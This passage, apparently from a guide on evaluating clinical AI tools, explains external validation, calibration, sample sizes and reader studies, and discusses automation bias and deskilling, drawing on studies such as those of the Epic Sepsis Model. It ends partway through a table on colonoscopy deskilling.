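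Latent class models treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement between tests. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns of results, which supply seven independent proportions. That is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), provided that the tests err independently. If two tests share errors, there are more unknowns than data. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that models with different assumptions about shared errors can all fit the data well and still give different accuracies. The method is poorly suited to an AI tool trained on the labels of one of the other tests, because their shared errors would make both look more accurate than they are. Researchers who do use it should report the estimates under several assumptions about shared errors.

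Judging a tool against later events avoids some of these difficulties, since a death or an advanced cancer does not depend on anyone's reading of a borderline image. It can also credit the tool for detecting signs that experts don't recognise. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, two AI models marked the right spot on some mammograms taken four years before screening found a cancer there. Radiologists who reviewed these images classed 23 of 26 for one model and 24 of 27 for the other as negative or as showing only a non-specific sign. If the radiologists' reading were the standard, most of those marks would count as false alarms. But the women in this comparison all developed cancer, so it doesn't show how many similar marks appear in women who never do. To find that out, researchers have to follow everyone the tool marks.

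For the X-ray tool, a defensible plan is to give a CT scan to every flagged patient and a large random sample of the others, biopsy anything suspicious, and search the cancer registry for everyone one and two years later. The team can then report sensitivity against each standard separately. For a depression tool, two trained interviewers should each question the same patients without seeing the tool's result, and a third clinician should settle their disagreements. The published results should include how well the interviewers agreed with each other. If their kappa is 0.3, even a tool that matches them is not reliable enough to diagnose anyone, and the clinic should at most use it to decide whom to interview.

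## Testing the tool where it was not built

Suppose the manufacturer of the chest X-ray tool tested it on a realistic series of patients and used CT scans, biopsies and cancer registries to determine who had lung cancer. The 90% sensitivity was still measured only at the hospitals that supplied the X-rays. The buyer's hospital has its own machines, patients and practices, any of which can change the figure.

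### Whose patients, and who runs the test

Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), statisticians at the FDA, warn in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* that internal validation tends to give overly optimistic results. A common mistake, they say, is to split one database at random into training and test data. Both sets then share the same scanners, coding habits and local population, so the test leaves out the variation found at other sites.

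| Type of validation | Source of the test patients | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The hospitals and years that supplied the training data | The tool fits its training patients too closely |
| Temporal | The same hospitals, in a later period | New equipment, new illnesses or new ways of recording data |
| Geographical | Other hospitals | Dependence on the original hospitals' machines, coding or care |
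| Local | The hospital that plans to use the tool | Anything peculiar to that hospital, including a faulty link to its records |

The last three are forms of external validation, provided nobody changes the tool. Chen and colleagues advise developers to lock the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data.

It also matters who runs the test. A manufacturer that does its own geographical validation chooses the sites, the definition of disease and the results to publish. Outsiders have less reason to make choices that flatter the tool. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), for example, compares a company's reported performance with the researchers' own results from two children's emergency departments that were already using its product.

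### Why accuracy falls

Spectrum bias often explains part of the fall, but hospitals also differ in how they produce data. X-ray machines from different makers process images differently. One hospital may order a blood test for everybody while another orders it only for the sickest patients, so having a result at all means something different in each. Conditions can also change within one hospital. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts from a sepsis model when the pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had reduced patient numbers.

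Some tools fail because they never learned to recognize the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a program on X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the images from one and 1% of those from the other. The program's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third. A neural network could also tell almost perfectly which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the image. Ranking patients only by hospital would have reached an AUC of 0.86 at the first two institutions.

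Researchers call this shortcut learning. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found it again in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another, and programs trained on such collections scored almost perfectly on images from the same sources but far worse on images from new hospitals. Developers have since tried to remove shortcuts during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that removing shortcuts based on patients' demographic characteristics worked on data like the training data, but often not in new settings. A buyer therefore can't rely on a manufacturer's assurance that it has removed shortcuts.

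Leakage, a different fault, occurs when the test gives the tool information it would not have in real use. One case, already described, is a patient whose images appear in both the training and the test data. A less obvious case is an input that exists only because a doctor already suspects the disease. If the X-ray tool also read referral forms, it could score well by picking out the ones marked "urgent, possible cancer", but the general practitioner would learn nothing new.

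Researchers can also inflate accuracy by choosing the threshold on the test data. Suppose a test set contains 40 cancers, and the tool finds 36 of them at the threshold fixed in advance, a sensitivity of 90%. Two of the four missed cancers scored just below that threshold. Lowering it enough to include them raises the sensitivity to 95%, but the next 40 patients with cancer may include nobody who scores between the two thresholds. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, says that researchers seldom acknowledge this problem in their papers and that reviewers often rate the risk of bias as low because they assume any threshold was set in advance. He asks researchers to state when and why they chose the threshold, test it on independent data and report results at other thresholds too.

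### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose electronic records are in more than half of US hospitals, released a tool for predicting sepsis. The first version used regression to turn data from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, which it updated every 15 to 20 minutes. The tool alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

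In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. They tested it on every adult admission to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, about 38,500 admissions, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

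Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the choice of reference standard. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A later study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. An outside study can therefore reproduce a developer's figure by using the developer's definition.

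Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before going live, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team more than ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which covers every threshold. Epic also said that customers could see the full formula, pointed to research in which the model beat another hospital system's existing warning score (MedCity News (2021)), and cited a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths in a sample of 11,500 patients (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Beating an existing score does not show that the model is good, because that score may be poor. If deaths did fall, that would matter more than any AUC, but an association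 does not establish that the alerts caused the fall.

The company's best point was its estimate that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, which Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The researchers had reported that the model caught only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, both figures seem to describe the same people. The hospital would have had to handle alerts on about 6,900 admissions to find them, or roughly 38 for each patient.

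A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, tested whether the model's scores reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model had an 87% chance of scoring a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The chance fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The higher scores probably reflected clinicians' judgement, through their orders for tests and antibiotics.

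The first version also did badly elsewhere. Across nine hospitals in one network, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Staff received an alert for 41% of the patients with sepsis, and half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

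Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible machine-learning method, trained on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each retrained it.

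| Health system | AUC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value at that score | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version improved on the first, which had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same places. It also depends much less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions from before clinicians had acted. But a threshold borrowed from another hospital could be badly wrong, because a score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory.

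Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, the model found 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. Alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the model was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely.

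Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, by hiding the scores from clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they found an AUC of 0.89 in 198,494 encounters, with a range of 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of those had sepsis. Among those admitted, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

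A tool's measured accuracy can depend as much on how its predictions are counted as on which patients it is tested on. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which takes one score per stay, gave an AUC of 0.86. That score is the highest in the hours just before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When the researchers judged every prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they assumed that staff muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, because early false alerts caused later, useful ones to be muted. Other teams have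 reported prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for retrained versions, so the 0.62 probably reflects both the strict method and the lack of retraining.

Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025 the second version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

### Calibration

If a tool is well calibrated, about ten out of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of lung cancer have the disease. To check this, researchers group patients by predicted risk and count the cancers in each group. Suppose that the X-ray tool gives these results in 10,000 patients:

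| Average predicted risk | Patients | Cancers predicted | Cancers found | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7,000 | 35 | 42 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 36 | 36 | 2% |
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 48 | 6% |
| 40% | 400 | 160 | 74 | 18.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 311 | 200 | 2% |

A calibration plot shows predicted risk along the bottom and observed risk up the side. Points on the diagonal are accurate predictions, points below it are overestimates, and points above it are underestimates. Here the first two points lie almost on the line and the other two fall well below it. A doctor who told a patient that her risk was 40% would be giving a figure more than twice the true one. Errors matter most near the level of risk at which a patient's decision would change. Someone who would accept a CT scan only at a risk of 10% or more would have one based on the tool's estimate, although the true risk in that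 group is 6%.

Statisticians summarise the plot with two numbers. The intercept compares the average predicted risk with the average observed risk, here 3.1% against 2%. The slope comes from fitting

log-odds of cancer = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where b is the slope and should be 1. In this example it is about 0.7. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which typically happens when a tool fits its training patients too closely.

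A poor calibration intercept is often easy to correct. If developers train a tool on a set in which half the X-rays show cancer, it will greatly overestimate the risk in a clinic where 2% do. The hospital can multiply the predicted odds by 0.02/0.98, so a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) becomes odds of 0.18, or a risk of 15.5%. This correction doesn't change how the tool ranks patients, so it can't improve an AUC of 0.63.

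A single summary score can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues report an estimated calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, of 0.05 for Sepsis-3. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower error, 0.029. The researchers call the model's calibration relatively poor.

### How many patients a validation needs

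Here too, the number of patients with the disease sets the size of the study. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

patients with the condition. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 139 cancers. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 139 cancers takes about 6,950 patients. At the 0.6% seen in the LungIMPACT trial, it takes about 23,200. Narrowing the margin to 3 points raises the requirement to 385 cancers.

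Estimating the tool's sensitivity to within 5 points takes 139 cancers, while the panel needed 378 earlier to show that sensitivity was above 85%. With 139 cancers and an estimate of exactly 90%, the interval would run from about 85% to 95%. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the estimate will be lower than that about half the time, and the tool would then fail the panel's test. A study of 139 cancers is therefore large enough to describe the tool's performance but too small to show reliably that a tool with 90% sensitivity exceeds the 85% minimum.

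Calibration needs its own sample size calculation. Dutta and colleagues used the method in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers decide in advance how precisely a study should estimate calibration as well as ranking. Under an older rule of thumb, a study needs at least 100 patients with the condition, and 200 for a reliable calibration curve.

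### How often tools get this test, and how they do

External validation was once rare. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2019) found it in only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical images. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 externally validated imaging algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. Performance fell on external data for 81% of the algorithms, and by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 24%.

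More recent evidence shows that many tools are still not tested in live use. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, and only 24% involved prospective deployment. Their pooled AUC of 0.65 is less useful because their data give one bleeding-risk model both an AUROC of 0.82 and an "AUC" of 0.14, and the second is probably the area under a different curve.

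*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures for several models with those of outside researchers. Epic's index for predicting which patients will deteriorate had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the company's 0.80. Its model for identifying patients near the end of life fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and the first sepsis model reached only 0.65. The readmission model fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70, but some of those studies covered unusual groups, such as cancer patients or people receiving antibiotics at home. Performance often drops in external validation, but a buyer can't assume it will drop by a standard amount.

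### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients differ between places, that hospitals measure things differently, and that both patients and measurements change over time. One good external validation therefore shows that a model worked in one place during one period, and calling the model "validated" overstates that result.

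Hospitals do not repeat a drug trial before prescribing the drug, but a tool that depends on when staff order blood tests is more sensitive to local habits than most drugs are. For example, the pooled AUC for the first version of the sepsis model had a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, which describes the average hospital. AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and a new buyer could have had a result anywhere in that range. A single evaluation for all hospitals would still have advantages, since many small hospitals have no data scientists and hundreds of separate studies of the same software would waste effort.

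A hospital can reasonably decide how much local testing it needs by looking at how much the tool's earlier results vary between hospitals. If a tool has performed almost identically at 20 varied hospitals, a short check that it works with local equipment may be enough. If the results differ widely, or come only from the manufacturer, the hospital should do a full study.

Two guides help a buyer to judge earlier studies. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It is the counterpart for risk models of STARD-AI for diagnostic tests, and its items include fairness and whether others can obtain the data and code. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for appraising such studies, as QUADAS-3 is for accuracy studies. It has 16 questions about how developers built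 a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. Separating the two is useful because the care taken in building a model doesn't show whether it was tested fairly or would pass a fair test. An appraiser using PROBAST+AI on Epic's original figures would have good grounds to question the billing codes. But no appraisal of other hospitals' studies can show how the tool performs on the buyer's own patients.

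### A local validation that a hospital can afford

Mass General Brigham's study is a good model. Its staff trained the sepsis tool on encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently for five and a half months in 2024 without changing it. Database queries identified the sepsis cases, so no patient needed an extra test, and the team checked the queries by reading 35 randomly chosen records.

A hospital could test the X-ray tool even more cheaply by starting with its archive. It would run the finished tool on about 7,000 consecutive X-rays that general practitioners had ordered, all at least a year old, then match the patients to the cancer registry to see who was diagnosed with lung cancer in the following year. Staff should include images that the tool rejects and exclude any that the manufacturer used for training. The registry will miss some cancers that the tool found and nobody diagnosed,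 so a radiologist should reread a sample of the flagged X-rays from patients with no recorded cancer. Staff could then run the tool on new X-rays for a few weeks, without showing clinicians the results, to find practical faults, such as one clinic's images never reaching the software.

The hospital can choose its own threshold, but it should use an older batch of X-rays to do so and keep the 7,000 X-rays for the test. Splitting the 7,000 in half would leave about 70 cancers for testing and increase the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% from 5 to 7 percentage points.

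A small hospital may find only 50 cancers. The margin of error on the tool's sensitivity is then about 8 points, which is too wide to confirm a claimed 90% but narrow enough to show a drop to 65%. The hospital could pool its results with neighbouring hospitals that have similar patients and equipment, while reporting each site separately.

Suppose the larger hospital finds that the tool flagged 110 of 139 cancers. Its sensitivity is 79%, with an interval from about 72% to 85%, so it does not meet the panel's minimum of 85%. The manufacturer may offer to lower the threshold until the tool catches 125 of the same 139 cancers. Before accepting the resulting 90% sensitivity, the hospital should test the new setting on a new set of X-rays and count the extra false alarms.

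## Testing clinicians and the tool together

Suppose the chest X-ray tool finds 90% of lung cancers in the second local test, using the hospital's new threshold. The hospital still can't tell how many cancers its radiologists will find with the tool's help, because they decide what to do about each flag.

Among 10,000 patients with 200 lung cancers, the radiologists find 160 when they read alone. Suppose the tool flags 156 of those and 24 of the 40 they miss, for a total of 180. If the radiologists kept all their own findings and accepted every correct flag, they would find 184 cancers (92%). If they dismissed every flag they disagreed with and dropped a suspicion whenever the tool cleared the X-ray, they would find 156 (78%), fewer than they find alone. The tool performs identically in both cases. Its 980 false alarms could also lead to hundreds of extra CT scans or hardly any, depending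 on how the radiologists respond.

Three kinds of study come between testing the software and running a full trial on patients. In a reader study, clinicians read old cases with and without the tool. In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients, but the people treating them do not see its output. In a small live study, a few clinicians use the tool in their ordinary work while researchers watch closely.

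### Reader studies

Most reader studies have a crossover design, in which each clinician reads the same cases with and without the tool. Clinicians differ so much that if a study compared two separate groups, a few strong readers in one group could easily hide the tool's effect unless the groups were very large. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that the sensitivity of individual radiologists reading chest X-rays without AI ranged from 20% to 93%.

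Half the readers should start with the tool and half without it, since people improve with practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, had radiologists read mammograms first without AI and later with it, so any benefit of practice would look like a benefit of AI. They left six weeks between the two readings, a gap called a washout, to give readers time to forget the images. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, left at least two weeks in one part of their experiment and checked whether that was enough. Radiologists' answers moved towards an AI prediction on the screen, but not towards one from an earlier session.

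The analysis has to account for the small number of radiologists and patients. If 20 radiologists each read the same 300 patients' X-rays with and without the tool, the study has 12,000 readings but only 20 radiologists and 300 patients. Treating the readings as independent will make the confidence intervals too narrow.

Reading in a study also differs from reading in a clinic. Half of the mammograms in Al-Bazzaz's study showed cancer, compared with five or six in every 1,000 in Swedish screening. In such a set most of the X-ray tool's flags would be correct, so readers would have good reason to trust them. In the clinic most would be false alarms, and a busy radiologist may stop checking them properly. Readers in a study also often lack the patient's notes and earlier images. Agarwal and colleagues found that the clinical history reduced radiologists' error by 4%, so a study that withholds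 it puts the unaided reader at a disadvantage.

### An accurate tool that did not help on average

Agarwal's team recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the clinical history and with or without an AI program's estimate of the probability of each finding. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its estimates with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have given an AUC of 0.88.

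The radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI than without it. They did use its predictions, which reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but fell when its predicted probability was in the middle range. They also took 4% longer with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to a language model also scored no better than doctors without it, although the model alone scored better.

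Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence. The second mistake is easy to make with the X-ray tool. When a radiologist reading alone suspects cancer, she is right 160 times out of 454, or 35% of the time. If the tool's false alarms were unrelated to hers, it would flag 156 of her 160 cancers and about 29 of her 294 false alarms, so the chance of cancer when both flag an X-ray would be 84%. But both are reading the same image, and a scar that misleads one may mislead the other. If the tool flagged 60% of her false alarms, the chance would be only 47%.

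Because of these mistakes, the researchers argue that a hospital should usually give each case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. That conclusion may not apply to other tools. The main analysis covers two broad findings, the reference standard was expert opinion, and the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand but had not had months of practice with it. The hospital would also need the evidence required for a replacement test before letting software read any X-rays alone.

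Yu and colleagues analysed 140 of these radiologists and 15 findings to see who benefits from AI. Neither years of experience, training in chest radiology, familiarity with AI nor accuracy without AI predicted who benefited. Reader studies can easily make the weakest readers seem to gain the most, because a radiologist who has a bad day in the unaided session will probably do better in the next one whatever the tool does. Yu's team avoided this by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false relationship between skill and benefit appeared.

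The accuracy of the AI's individual predictions mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the right answer, and rose by 17 points when the AI was off by more than 80 points. AI errors that large were rare.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a May 2026 review of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists used it. But in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction.

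### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

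| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The researchers invented the suggestions, 30% of those in the main set were wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. Still, the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

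*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports that false AI findings misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. These results are uncertain because each group made only 30 such readings in each condition.

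A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the effect matters for any tool that most readers will come to trust.

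Suppose that when the hospital's radiologists use the X-ray tool, they find 88% of the lung cancers it flags and 39% of those it misses. If the tool's sensitivity is 90%, they find 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 39%, or 83% of cancers, a little better than the 80% they find alone. If its sensitivity is 79%, as in the hospital's first local test, they find 78%, so the tool would make them worse even though it still flags most cancers.

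Developers often offer explanations, such as a highlighted area on an image, so that clinicians can spot the software's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether this works, using written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in each case. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which leaned towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

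According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Ordinary predictions raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way. They also could not examine a patient or order another test, and doing so might have protected some of them. In the neurosurgeons' experiment, too, adding explanations to the AI prediction raised accuracy only from 87.7% to 88.5%.

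### Silent trials

A silent trial exposes technical faults and shows how many images the tool rejects, how many flags it raises, and whether results arrive in time to be useful. Hiding the output from clinicians also avoids the distortion that live sepsis alerts can cause.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (March 2026) describes an evaluation of Google's mammography system. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a slightly lower specificity. Both sensitivities are low because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting care. The software worked, but the threshold needed recalibrating because the new data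 differed from the old. Without this step, clinicians would have been the first to encounter the problem.

A silent trial also shows a hospital how many alerts to expect. Suppose the radiology department reads 100 X-rays a day from general practitioners, and the tool has the 80% sensitivity and 82% specificity calculated earlier for a typical clinic. It would flag about 19 X-rays a day, of which one or two would show cancer. If a radiologist needs three minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the false alarms would take nearly an hour a day.

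Hiding the tool's output creates an ethical problem when the tool flags a cancer that the radiologist has missed. In the example at the start of this section, this would happen to 24 of 10,000 patients. The hospital can have a radiologist outside the clinical team review the disagreements at fixed intervals and recall patients where necessary. If the tool shares 60% of the radiologists' false alarms, that means rereading about 830 X-rays. The review is worthwhile, and it also shows how many more cancers the tool could help find. But a silent trial can't show whether radiologists would have believed the flags.

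### Small live studies

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI tool on real patients. Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published it in 2022 after consulting 151 experts. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers following it should report who the users were and how they were trained, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the tool during the study. They should also report how usable the tool was and how users' performance changed as they got used to it.

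The aim of a small study of clinicians using the tool is to find faults while they are still easy to fix, before a larger trial begins. Such a study is too small to show whether patients live longer, which takes a randomised trial.

Google's experience in Thailand shows what such a study can find. Its software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and had matched specialists in laboratory tests. Nurses in local clinics had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images away to be read, which could take up to ten weeks. The software was expected to give a result within minutes.

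Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken, and nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs they could read themselves. Under the study's rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared unnecessary trips. Uploading an image took 60 to 90 seconds on a slow connection, and a two-hour internet failure at one clinic halved the number of patients screened that day. The team later changed the rules so that specialists would review rejected images before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

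Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a larger prospective study in 2022, covering 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Specialists checked the software's results. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The software stayed accurate in ordinary clinics. But 31.5% of patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or images that could not be graded, which is a heavy load for a country with few retina specialists. Sensitivity does not measure that load or the nurses' difficulties.

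### Months and years of use

Clinicians' reliance on a tool can change long after a small study ends. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the findings, while others accepted almost all.

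The fall in the rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned the tool was usually right, or that they had stopped checking. The rate alone doesn't show which. The researchers also looked at follow-up scans of patients in whom a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism after the AI had found none. On 54% of the scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but clots can also dissolve with treatment in that time.

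Another worry is deskilling, the loss of an ability that clinicians no longer practise unaided. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers measured how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

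Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called the study the first with real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. Others doubted that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned that other factors could have influenced the result. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first, so workload may have played a part, and the patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time, and comparing the same doctors before and after cannot rule out the effects of workload or patient differences.

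*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
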